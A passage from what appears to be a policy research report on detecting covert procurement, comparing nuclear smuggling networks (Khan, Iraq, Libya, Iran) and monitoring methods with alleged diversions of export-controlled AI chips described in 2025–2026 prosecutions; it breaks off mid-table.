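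Libya had been receiving centrifuges from the network since 1997, six years before the seizure. It had also been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States since March 2003, so the seizure did not start the talks, but it made denial much harder. RUSI adds that the parts gave the two governments physical proof they could use without exposing some of their sources.

The officials at Taranto missed other containers on the BBC China. Albright and Hinderstein report that the ship was also carrying many centrifuge parts made in Turkey, which later reached Libya. The officials knew which boxes had come from SCOPE, where they had a source, but they seem to have known much less about the Turkish workshops.

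Accounts differ on when the missed parts arrived. Tahir said a Turkish consignment got through two weeks after the seizure, while Laufer reports that the BBC China delivered a container of P-2 parts in March 2004. These may have been separate deliveries. Libya, which had given up the programme by March, reported the container to the Americans and the IAEA and warned that more might be on the way.

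The governments kept the seizure secret for some time. Albright and Hinderstein think the news still came out too early, because some members of the network destroyed evidence after realising that the authorities had found them out.

### What inspectors and defectors found

In April 1990, an Iraqi spokesman answered the trigger-device accusations by pointing out that the IAEA regularly visited Iraq's nuclear sites. It did, but it inspected only the sites and material that Iraq had declared. Iraq had not declared its electromagnetic programme, which was by then about nine years old.

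Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War gave inspectors the right to go much further. In the spring of 1991 Iraq still denied having any enrichment programme. An Iraqi engineer then defected and told American officials about the electromagnetic equipment, and satellites spotted large round objects that Iraqi crews were moving between sites. On 28 June inspectors caught up with a convoy of trucks near Fallujah. Iraqi guards fired over their heads, but the inspectors photographed the loads, which included parts of the separators. Iraq admitted to the programme on 7 July.

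Iraq continued to hide much of its centrifuge work, including the main research site at Rashidiya and the extent of its foreign help. Four years of intrusive inspections had not uncovered these when Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq could no longer be sure what the inspectors would learn. Within weeks it led them to hundreds of thousands of pages of documents at a chicken farm, which it blamed Kamel for hiding, and disclosed a plan to make one bomb quickly from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards.

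The papers included a memo recording the 1990 offer made in Khan's name. This gave inspectors a lead to the Khan network eight years before the seizure at Taranto. Laufer says the inquiry could not establish whether the memo was genuine. Albright and Hinderstein count the memo among the hints that the United States and its allies failed to follow up.

Libya gave up its programme voluntarily, so inspectors learned far more there. Albright and Hinderstein write that the first information from Libya pointed to about half a dozen important workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East. Libya also handed over a warhead design, though its first account of the programme was incomplete.

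The seizure and Libya's cooperation made it hard for Pakistan's government to keep protecting Khan. Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, recalled telling President Musharraf in early 2004 that within weeks Washington would publish what it knew. Khan confessed on television that February, and Musharraf pardoned him soon afterwards.

### Natanz and the uranium particles

Iran had been working on centrifuges for 17 years when the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, named Natanz as a secret nuclear site in August 2002. The group described it as a nuclear fuel plant. American intelligence reportedly already knew about the site. That December, the Institute for Science and International Security published satellite images and argued that the site was an enrichment plant. IAEA officials confirmed this when they visited in February 2003.

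The plant was not yet running, and Iran said it had never put uranium into a centrifuge. Inspectors wanted to test this claim by wiping surfaces with small cloths at Kalaye Electric, a former watch factory in Tehran where Iran had developed its centrifuges. Laboratories can measure the enrichment of a single particle of uranium dust from such a cloth. Iran refused to allow samples there until August 2003, and by then it had substantially refurbished the building. The laboratories still found particles of enriched uranium, some of it highly enriched. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

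The particles could also have meant something more serious, that Iran had secretly made highly enriched uranium itself. Iran said they had come into the country on second-hand parts, so the IAEA took samples in Pakistan and asked to test Pakistani centrifuges. In 2005, Kerr quoted the agency as saying that the evidence "tends, on balance, to support" Iran's explanation. The sampling also disproved another Iranian statement and helped confirm who the supplier was.

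### Failures to notice and decisions to wait

| Case | First warning | Decisive evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan's theft of centrifuge designs | Veerman's anonymous calls, 1975 | His detailed account, September 1976 | Dutch investigation, 1979; conviction, 1983, later overturned |
| Pakistan's inverter orders | British discovery, 1977 or 1978 | British assessment linking them to a centrifuge plant, 1978 | Export ban and protests, from late 1978 |
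| Matrix Churchill's sales to Iraq | Informants' reports, 1987 | Independent evidence about Nassr, January 1989 | Customs visit, June 1990 |
| Iraq's capacitor order | CSI's report, 1988 | Specifications agreed with CSI, September 1989 | Seizure, March 1990 |
| Iraq's electromagnetic programme | None that anyone acted on before the war | Photographs of the convoy, June 1991 | Iraqi admission, July 1991, then dismantling |
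| Khan's sales to Iran | Western suspicions, by the early 1990s | Visit to Natanz and uranium particles, 2003 | Iran's agreement to suspend enrichment, October 2003 |
| Khan's sales to Libya | Penetration of the network, by 2000 | Tracking of the SCOPE shipment, August 2003 | Seizure, October 2003 |

One explanation for these delays is that governments did not see the signs. This fits the electromagnetic programme best. It also fits the years when Khan turned from buying for Pakistan to selling abroad. Laufer says Western intelligence completely missed this change because it was watching only Pakistan's own bomb programme.

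The other explanation is that governments saw the signs and chose to wait. The Matrix Churchill papers are good evidence of this, because officials wrote down their reasons. Britain wanted to protect its informants and its exports, and it still approved the licences after independent evidence had removed part of the need to protect the informants. With Pakistan, the alliance mattered more. The United States cut off aid in April 1979 over the enrichment plant at Kahuta, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December it needed Pakistan's help and, as Laufer puts it, imposed no meaningful sanctions. Albright and Hinderstein also blame competing American priorities for the failure to stop Khan in the 1980s and 1990s.

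Even so, information held by one part of a government might not reach the official who needed it. A British trade official complained in 1990 that his department had briefed its minister on machine-tool exports without knowing what Customs had found. This was partly a result of secrecy, because the more tightly an agency protects its informants, the fewer licensing officers can use the informants' reports.

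Waiting did no harm in the capacitor case, because CSI and US Customs controlled the goods. They let the order run for about 18 months and learned who the buyer was and what he wanted. Nobody had that control over the Khan network. Laufer dates Libya's receipt of the warhead design to late 2001 or early 2002, after American intelligence had got inside the network. Officials could intercept a container of casings at the last moment, but once the drawings had been copied, seizing one set would not have recovered the others.

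The published record may exaggerate how often governments waited on purpose. Some of the evidence comes from people it helps to excuse, such as Lubbers, whose government had let Khan leave, and the Matrix Churchill directors, who were on trial. Officials also tend to write memos when they decide to wait, but have no reason to write one when they see nothing unusual in an order.

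## Import monitoring, suppliers' reports and trade records

Informants and defectors did much to expose the three networks, but no government can count on having one. From the early 1990s, some companies, governments and inspectors began routinely looking for secret purchases. One of the cheapest ways to detect them is to collect the enquiries that sellers refuse.

A seller learns from an enquiry what a customer wants before anything ships, often with exact specifications and quantities. A customer who is refused but still needs the goods will probably ask someone else. If all the companies that turned away Dietrich Hinze, Iraq's German purchasing agent, had reported him to the same office, that office would have had a list of what Iraq lacked.

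### Leybold's change of policy

*Creation of Leybold's Internal Compliance System* (Albright, 2002) reports that the German vacuum-equipment maker Leybold supplied nuclear programmes outside international inspection in Iraq, Pakistan and South Africa during the 1970s and 1980s. Some of its staff may have known what the equipment was for. An Iraqi official's trip report indicates they knew that Iraq wanted a foundry to make uranium metal for weapons. Iraq never bought the foundry, Leybold denied knowingly supplying any weapons programme, and no prosecution succeeded.

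The company lost business in Japan and the United States because of press coverage of these sales. In October 1990 it brought in new managers, who fired several people and set up an export control office. In March 1992 the board announced that the company would put non-proliferation ahead of sales and refuse even a legal export if it had reason to believe the goods were for nuclear weapons.

Staff now had to complete a form at each stage of a sale, from the first quotation to shipment. One form had 26 questions, including whether a middleman was involved, whether the customer was offering unusually good terms, and whether Leybold's staff could see the rest of the plant. The shipping department could not release anything without the export control office's signature, even to a customer in Germany.

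By 1993 the office had handled about 3,500 cases. It also kept a database of enquiries, which it used to identify at least one buyer who came back under another name. After Leybold refused an order from India, the same request arrived from a trading company in Bangkok, and later from a firm in Moscow. The head of the office said this sort of thing had happened "more than once". Without a record of the first refusal, the Bangkok company might have looked like a new customer.

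The policy cost Leybold tens of millions of Deutschmarks in lost orders. The company refused to sell Israel's Soreq nuclear centre spare parts for about 100 pumps, and had to pay India a substantial penalty for declining to start up a furnace it had already sold. Some American officials still called Leybold hypocritical. Most of the evidence for the change comes from Leybold's own managers, who wanted to restore its reputation. Albright doesn't say whether the refused buyers found another supplier.

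Leybold had trouble finding out who its customers really were. *Building a Corporate Nonproliferation Ethic* (Albright and Gray, 1993) reports that neither Germany nor the United States had a central database of front companies, and that much of what the two governments knew was classified. A company that wanted to refuse orders from front companies often had to identify them on its own.

### Pooling enquiries at the IAEA

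Leybold's database could identify only buyers who returned to Leybold. Suppose three manufacturers in different countries each receive a small enquiry in the same month, one for vacuum valves, one for pressure transducers and one for ring magnets. Each has a plausible civilian explanation, but if an analyst sees all three and notices that they give the same fax number, the combination points to a centrifuge plant. Iraq had mixed its shopping lists to prevent this kind of comparison.

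In November 2004, after Libya's disclosures, the IAEA set up the Nuclear Trade and Technology Analysis Unit to make such comparisons. *Unfair Trade* (Tarvainen, 2009), an article by the unit's head in the agency's magazine, describes the work. The agency had earlier picked up weak signs of Libya's programme but had not known whether they mattered. The unit brought everything the agency knew about procurement networks into one place.

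In 2006 the IAEA began asking governments to pass on information from their companies. It had contacted about 20 states by the end of 2007, and several soon began sending it details of exports they had refused and enquiries that companies had left unfilled. *Analysis of Nuclear Relevant Information on International Procurement and Industrial Activities* (Marinova, 2014) reports that by 2014 some states were supplying the complete original details of enquiries. These details can include clues that a summary might leave out, such as the mention of hydrofluoric acid in Iran's enquiry for pressure transducers.

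All of this was voluntary. The IAEA's staff had proposed that its Board of Governors ask every member state for such information, but the committee considering this could not agree on a recommendation. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group told one another which exports they had refused, so that a buyer could not simply try another country, but as of 2009 they did not regularly tell the agency.

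The unit's success is hard to judge, partly because states share the information in confidence. Neither Tarvainen nor Marinova mentions a secret programme that the enquiries exposed, and in 2009 Tarvainen saw no sign that covert nuclear trade was shrinking. The method also depends on a seller becoming suspicious, so it misses a convincing front company.

### Notification of Iraq's imports

Some dual-use goods, such as vaccines, still entered Iraq legally under the UN embargo. In 1995 the Security Council decided to let Iraq sell oil to pay for humanitarian supplies, which meant inspectors would soon have far more imports to monitor.

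Security Council Resolution 1051, passed in 1996, required Iraq and the supplier's government to separately notify the IAEA and UNSCOM, the UN commission that preceded UNMOVIC, before any listed dual-use item was shipped. Each notice could be checked against the other. The resolution didn't require anyone to approve the sale. Inspectors could examine the goods at the border, follow them to the warehouse and the user, and compare the notices with the declarations Iraq filed every six months.

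The rule made a violation much easier to prove. Without it, inspectors who found an unexplained lathe in an Iraqi workshop would have had to show what it was for, and Iraq could always have named a civilian use. Under Resolution 1051, they had to show only that the lathe was on the list and that Iraq had not reported it. Because Iraq had a lawful way to buy the lathe, buying it any other way was a breach, whatever its purpose. The same reasoning would apply to a chip registry.

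The system worked fairly well while inspectors were in the country. UNMOVIC found no evidence that Iraq had tried to use its declared imports for banned programmes between 1996 and December 1998, when the inspectors left. But inspectors found listed foreign goods that had come in outside the system. Iraq said its factories had bought them on the "local market", meaning from private Iraqi traders. UNMOVIC's accounts give no total for the notifications, so the undeclared purchases cannot be compared with the declared ones.

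Between 1999 and 2002, when there were no inspectors in Iraq, the suppliers' governments kept sending notices. Iraq kept writing its own notices but sent them only shortly before inspections resumed in November 2002. Meanwhile, the private traders became Iraq's main source of supply. A state company used one of them to import at least 380 engines from SA-2 anti-aircraft missiles. The engines went to the programme building the Al Samoud 2, a missile that UNMOVIC ruled illegal in 2003.

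Other purchases in those years were less serious. Iraq obtained DNA sequencers and corrosion-resistant chemical equipment without UN permission, but UNMOVIC found that it had used them for permitted work, and Iraq later declared most of these goods. An unreported purchase therefore proved that Iraq had broken the import rules, but inspectors still had to find out whether it was building weapons.

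Records of past imports helped inspectors in Iraq. They identified one former supplier from the original packaging of materials they found there. The supplier told them the types and quantities of bacterial growth medium it had sold, and they used those figures to press Iraq until it admitted parts of its biological weapons programme in 1995. Iraq knew that some suppliers had talked but not what they had said, so its declarations often named suppliers the inspectors had never heard of.

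In 2002 the Security Council added a stricter system, under which UNMOVIC and the IAEA reviewed proposed contracts before the goods were sold. The Council abolished that review after the 2003 invasion. Resolution 1051 stayed formally in force, but it probably had little effect without inspectors. The Council closed UNMOVIC in June 2007 and lifted the remaining weapons-related restrictions in December 2010.

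UNMOVIC concluded that export controls, notifications and on-site inspections were all necessary. The missile engines support this conclusion, though an inspection body could be expected to say that inspections matter.

### The procurement channel for Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal gave Iran a lawful way to buy goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists. From January 2016, a state that wanted to allow such a sale had to send the UN Security Council a proposal that stated the end use. A working group set up under the deal reviewed the proposal, and the Council then approved or refused it. Iran had to let the exporting state check how the buyer was using any dual-use goods. This procedure was stricter than the one under Resolution 1051, which had required only notice.

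States submitted only a few dozen proposals, a small number for a country with large oil, car and chemical industries. The Council approved more than half of them. American sanctions probably deterred many sellers, especially after the United States left the deal in May 2018. The four shipments that the United Arab Emirates seized in 2016 and 2017 suggest that some buyers avoided the channel. Showing that those sales had broken the rules did not require proof that the goods were for centrifuges.

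Resolution 1051 had required Iraq itself to report, whereas under the Iran deal the exporting state submitted the proposal. This made it less clear who had broken the rules when a proposal was missing, and Iran could argue that the seller was at fault. An agreement that makes the buyer report its own purchases leaves less room for that excuse.

The channel ended when UN sanctions returned. In August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the "snapback", which would restore the old sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. According to a United Nations account, the Council failed to do so on 19 September and again at a later attempt. The old resolutions took effect again on 28 September (Arms Control Today, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). They restrict trade in goods with nuclear or missile uses (Nichols, 2025, *UN Arms Embargo,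 Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme*). Russia and China rejected the move.

Losing the channel may make secret nuclear purchases harder to distinguish from civilian ones. An Iranian chemical plant that needs a controlled valve now has to use much the same brokers as the centrifuge programme, so the fact that a valve was smuggled is weaker evidence of who wanted it.

### Comparing two countries' trade figures

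Governments collect customs records for taxes and statistics, so the records exist even when nobody sends the notice that a notification system depends on. Every legal shipment should appear twice, once as an export and once as an import. Mirror analysis compares the two figures for the same product and period to look for discrepancies, as the IMF's *The Use of Mirror Data by Customs Administrations* explains.

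Here is an invented example, showing one year's trade in vacuum pumps from a country called Arland:

| Destination | Exports reported by Arland | Imports reported by the destination |
|---|---|---|
| Borland | $10.0 million | $10.6 million |
| Corland | $8.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Dorland | None | $5.4 million |

The gap for Borland is probably just freight and insurance, which import values usually include and export values usually don't. In the other two rows, Arland's exporters seem to have declared $5 million of pumps for Corland that went on to Dorland, where customs recorded them as coming from Arland. This could be diversion, or Corland could be a port where traders routinely re-export goods.

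If Dorland were buying in secret, it would probably not publish the $5.4 million figure. An analyst would then see that $5 million of pumps were unaccounted for in Corland, but not where they had gone.

Honest reporting also produces large gaps. Harvard Growth Lab's *When Numbers Diverge* gives an example from 2023 in which one country reported $603 million in exports to another, which reported $1.1 billion in imports. Countries value goods differently, assign them to different product codes and disagree about where they came from. A centrifuge programme's entire order for one part could create a gap of a few million dollars, which can easily go unnoticed among these discrepancies.

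Product codes can also be too broad to identify controlled goods. Customs services use the Harmonized System, which sorts all traded goods into about 5,000 groups. The pressure transducers that centrifuge plants need share code 9026.20 with ordinary pressure gauges. Versino, Cojazzi and Contini, in *Understanding nuclear trade*, tried to separate them by price. They took two years of monthly exports under this code to an unnamed country and kept only the entries with an average price of $800 to $1,200, because a controlled transducer costs about $1,000. These entries merited a closer look but did not prove that a controlled transducer had been sold.

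The method works best for small shipments, because published statistics give only an average price. If a country exports 10 transducers at $1,000 and 990 simple gauges at $20 in the same month, the average is about $30, which hides the transducers. The filter would also have missed transducers at the price Iran paid Sihai Cheng, about $1,800 each. A seller who wants to hide a shipment can also declare a false price or product.

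The *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016-2020* ranks codes by combining estimates of how likely trade under each code is to be a controlled item and how likely that item is to be for nuclear use. Analysts can then concentrate on the highest-ranked codes.

The IAEA uses public trade figures mainly to check what states have told it. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* describes an analyst comparing a state's declarations with sources such as the UN's Comtrade database and looking for quantities, dates or company names that don't match. If something looks wrong, the agency can question the state or send inspectors. A discrepancy is more useful to the IAEA than to an outside researcher, because a state with a safeguards agreement has to respond to the agency's questions.

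### Searching individual shipments

Some countries also release records of individual shipments, including the names of the sender and recipient. These records are much more useful than national totals for finding front companies. In 2009 the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, an American research group, used such records to show that a Chinese missile exporter under a US import ban was still making dozens of sales to the United States through a little-known subsidiary. Godsey and Lincy (2017), in *Tracking Proliferation through Trade Data*, report that the US Treasury then added the subsidiary's name to its sanctions list.

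They also describe large gaps in the records. A shipment from China to Iran would show the Chinese sender but only "Iran" as the destination. Exporters write the cargo descriptions themselves and can keep them vague. Researchers at King's College London confirmed that a Chinese company had sent dual-use goods to a probable Pakistani front company, but could not tell whether the goods had gone on to North Korea, as an Indian news agency had alleged.

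Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland (2021), in *Signals in the Noise*, tested several ways of searching shipment records on a large scale. Searching for product codes from the export control lists was little help in finding new suspects because the codes were too broad. Following trading relationships worked better. For Pakistan, they started with 55 organisations that the United States or Japan had already identified as buying for the nuclear programme. They found those organisations' foreign suppliers, then looked for other Pakistani companies that bought from the same suppliers.

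This produced 3,080 new names from 36,000 shipments. The researchers then ranked them by risk, and BIS later put at least six of the highest-risk companies on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations. Most of the 3,080 were probably ordinary customers, so the method narrows a search but still leaves many companies to check.

A second test used an autoencoder, a machine-learning model that learns to compress and reconstruct records. The researchers trained it on trade records that left out companies with reported links to a weapons programme. It therefore reconstructed ordinary shipments well and made larger errors on unfamiliar shipments. Analysts could then examine those shipments.

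The model produced 50 leads from 4.3 million records. BIS listed at least four companies that the model had picked out before the project ended. Another lead was a company about half an hour from an enrichment site that had imported lathes, bearings and valves but had no visible presence online or in company registers. The relationship search had missed it because it had no recorded trade with known buyers. The United States later acted against two of its suppliers.

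Four listings is a respectable result for a first screening of millions of records. But the test can't show how many secret buyers the model missed, because nobody has a complete list of them. The method also needs governments to keep publishing the records. Arterburn and colleagues expect that some may restrict access or change what they release, and a state buying in secret has a reason to do so.

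### A Pakistani network that kept replacing its companies

Pakistan publishes shipping manifests with company names. The Wisconsin Project combined these with company registers and website registration records to follow one network for years, and published the results in *Sidestepping Sanctions* (2023).

In March 2020 BIS blacklisted Pegasus, a trading company in the United Arab Emirates, and NESTACC, an engineering supplier in Islamabad. BIS did not say they were connected, but shipping records showed that Pegasus had been sending NESTACC dual-use goods since at least 2014. NESTACC's owner had also registered his company's website with a Pegasus email address.

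| Company | Place and role | When it appeared | When BIS listed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus | UAE, supplier | Trading with NESTACC by 2014 | March 2020 |
| NESTACC | Islamabad, buyer | Buying from Pegasus by 2014 | March 2020 |
| Odyssey | UAE, supplier | Business licence issued May 2020 | February 2022 |
| Genesis | Islamabad, buyer | Receiving goods from Odyssey by April 2021 | Not listed by June 2023 |
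| Taantu | UAE, supplier | Incorporated March 2022 | Not listed by June 2023 |

Odyssey got its licence two months after BIS listed Pegasus, and Pegasus's manager was one of Odyssey's shareholders. Genesis had an office in the same building as NESTACC and shared an executive with it. Odyssey sent Genesis more than 80 shipments. Less than a month after BIS listed Odyssey, the network had set up Taantu, whose website shared a Pakistani internet address with the websites of NESTACC, Odyssey and Genesis. Taantu sent Genesis more than 40 shipments in the second half of 2022.

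The records are good evidence that the companies were part of the same network, but weaker evidence of where the goods ended up. The Wisconsin Project says only that Pakistan's nuclear and missile organisations may have received some of them. The companies were also easier to link because the network reused buildings, people and web servers. A more careful network might have left only the goods and the customer to connect Taantu with Odyssey.

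The records exposed the network but did not stop it. Odyssey's first shipment appeared in them in September 2020, and BIS blacklisted the company 17 months later. The Wisconsin Project recommends targeting the people who run such companies, since they can register a new company much faster than BIS can list the old one.

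## How export-controlled AI chips have been diverted

Most of the public evidence about AI chip smuggling comes from prosecutors. Between President Trump's return to office and mid-November 2026, the US government charged 17 people in six investigations over semiconductors allegedly worth billions of dollars, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Taiwan and Singapore have also brought cases. Indictments contain only allegations, and the largest US case has not yet gone to trial.

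| Case | Amount | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million allegedly diverted | One defendant has pleaded guilty, one denies the charges and one is at large |
| Megaspeed | About 136,000 chips imported for $4.6 billion; the US has not said that any were diverted | Criminal investigation; no public charges by 1 December 2026 |
| Earthmade Computer | Over $300 million of servers | Agents arrested the owner in October 2026 |
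| Hao Global | Over 7,000 chips ordered for about $160 million | The buyer has pleaded guilty |
| Taiwan | 130 servers, 74 of which allegedly reached China | Prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 |
| Janford Realtor | Over $3.8 million in payments from China | Prosecutors charged four people in November 2025 |

### The Super Micro servers

Super Micro is a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, its co-founder; Steven Chang, the former general manager of its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker.

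The buyer on paper was a Southeast Asian firm that the indictment calls Company-1. According to the charges described in eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, Liaw and Chang directed Company-1's executives to order the servers. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its site in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

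The $2.5 billion that news reports often give as the size of this diversion is the value of everything Company-1 bought under the arrangement in 2024 and 2025. The most specific allegation is that about $510 million of servers, some with B200 and H200 chips, went to China in three weeks between late April and mid-May 2025.

According to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment alleges that the conspirators filled Company-1's warehouses with non-working replica servers so that Super Micro's compliance staff would think the real ones had never left Southeast Asia. Those staff recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* adds that one auditor was away at the time, lodging with a buyer in the region. It is unclear whether all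 the recorded servers were replicas. If they were, and each real server held eight chips, the replicas stood in for nearly 17,000 chips.

The US Commerce Department sent its own inspectors that December. Prosecutors cite a recording from 18 December, the eve of the visit, in which Sun and others use a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from one machine to another. They also allege that Sun posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm while answering the inspectors' questions. EconoTimes does not say who made the recording or what first led investigators to the scheme.

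Sun is the only one of the three to have admitted guilt. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods. His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and the court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan, out of reach of an American court. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

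### Charges in Taiwan and Singapore

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people with illegally selling AI servers to Chinese customers. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that the accused include Super Micro employees and a senior Nvidia manager, surnamed Zhang, whom prosecutors called the "central figure". It was the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports.

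The case concerns 130 servers built around the B300, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips. EconoTimes reports that 74 of them allegedly entered China. Dent (2026), in *Taiwan reportedly indicted NVIDIA employees for exporting prohibited AI servers to China*, remarked that smuggling seemed to be continuing even though Washington had relaxed its restrictions. But the B300 is far too powerful to qualify under the relaxed policy, so Chinese customers still had little hope of getting a licence for it.

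Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its prosecutors have used fraud law. In February 2025 they charged three men with fraud by false representation, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about where the goods would end up. The servers went on to Malaysia. At a press conference that March, Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said his government had "no visibility beyond our borders". It had asked Malaysia what happened to the servers and asked the United States for the suppliers' records.

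In July 2026 the Singapore Police Force (2026) announced further charges in the case, including fraud, against four people, three of whom also faced money-laundering charges. It also announced charges against four companies, three from the Aperia group and one called Luxuriate Your Life.

Prosecutors in these cases can rely on a false statement to the supplier, without proving that the chips reached China. Similarly, failing to report a lathe was enough to put Iraq in breach of the import rules that applied to it.

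### Megaspeed's imports

Suspicions about Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company, rest largely on a mismatch between the number of chips it imported and the number seen in its data centres. Malaysian and Indonesian customs records show that it imported about 136,000 AI chips between its launch in 2023 and November 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator. More than half were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. When Nvidia's staff visited the data centres, they saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips.

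Nvidia said it had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. It would not say whether the chips in storage accounted for the rest. Chips can sit in a warehouse for months while their owner waits for a building or a power connection, so the gap is a reason to count the chips but doesn't prove diversion. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips.

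The Commerce Department says it noticed suspicious activity through its own monitoring for chip diversion, rather than through an insider's tip, and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

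The customs records show another batch of Blackwell chips arriving in late 2025, months after Nvidia stopped selling. These may have come from orders already in progress or from a reseller.

Singapore began a separate investigation in February 2025 into suspected false declarations over server purchases, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). A year later, the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Megaspeed's chief executive had committed any offence. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company, and they warned her and barred her from returning to Singapore, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed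 after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that the investigation of the company is still open.

On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the reason BIS gave, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. BIS did not say in the rule that a diversion had taken place. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges or court filings as of 1 December.

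Megaspeed could be by far the largest case if it did divert chips. If it did not, one of the region's biggest importers spent two years under suspicion because nobody could readily say where its chips were. New cases keep appearing, and Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers.

### Buyers inside the United States

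A smuggler can make a purchase from an American seller look domestic by buying through an American company. The seller then sees no export that needs a license, and the paperwork misidentifies the customer.

The Justice Department investigated Hao Global, a Texas company run by Alan Hsu, in Operation Gatekeeper, which it announced on 8 December 2025 (The Wire China, 2026). According to Hsu's plea agreement, he initially agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from the computer maker Lenovo for around $160 million. Lenovo told The Wire China that it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part in the scheme.

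Prosecutors in Houston also allege that workers at an American warehouse removed Nvidia's markings from goods and replaced them with the label of a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN". Hsu's guilty plea does not establish what other defendants did, so the relabelling remains an allegation.

The Janford Realtor case, which involved fake end-user contracts, is much smaller. Prosecutors in Florida say the property company had never completed a property deal and served as the buyer for AI chips bound for China. It allegedly obtained the chips through a company in Alabama, according to Fortune (2025). The Department of Justice dates the conspiracy from September 2023 to November 2025. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* reports that investigators traced more than $3.8 million in wire transfers from China to the defendants. If the seller had looked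 into the company, its lack of property deals would have been easy to question.

The most recent large American case involves Earthmade Computer, a Californian company. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that federal agents arrested the company's owner and accuse him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers containing controlled Nvidia components. The alleged total, so far unproven, is nearly twice the value of Hsu's order.

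One alleged scheme seems to have failed at the point of sale. Within two weeks of the Super Micro indictment, prosecutors charged two Americans and a Hong Kong national with conspiring, from mid-2023, to buy servers from a Californian hardware company through a firm in Thailand. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* quotes Nvidia, which said that the would-be smugglers had not passed its checks and "did not receive GPUs from us". Nvidia has an interest in presenting the case this way, and its statement covers only chips that it would have supplied itself, although a buyer it turns away can try a reseller.

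### Purchases that appear in Chinese records

Researchers have also looked for smuggled chips in recipients' records. *Covert Compute* (C4ADS, 2026), a report by a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for about $1.7 million.

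The chips were usually a small part of much bigger contracts for many products, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no licence to sell Nvidia's products. In one contract, a state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100s for a communications management platform. Its supplier was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

Only one of the four examples in C4ADS's fact sheet, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, is an awarded contract that names a restricted AI chip. Another was a tender that Shanghai Maritime University had not yet awarded. A third, at Peking University, listed controlled networking equipment, and the last covered a facial-recognition server of unspecified make. The total of 56 may still be right, but the published examples do little to support it.

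Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers. C4ADS thinks the real number is almost certainly higher, because it counted only chips named in the documents. Chinese tax invoices record a larger purchase by a company called Sharetronic, which bought about 300 servers, mostly made by Super Micro, and sold them to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. The invoices do not show exactly which chips the servers held or where they came from, though every available option was under US export controls at the time.

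C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of around $270,000 each, which is roughly the price of one eight-chip server. Their combined value is less than 3 per cent of the value of what Company-1 allegedly diverted in three weeks, though many small shipments could add up.

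### How the methods compare with nuclear smuggling

| Method | In a nuclear case | In an AI chip case |
|---|---|---|
| Front company | Meed International, which bought 75 items for Iraq's enrichment work | Janford Realtor, the property company with no property deals |
| Transit hub | Dubai, where the Khan network repackaged centrifuge parts for Libya | Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Taiwan |
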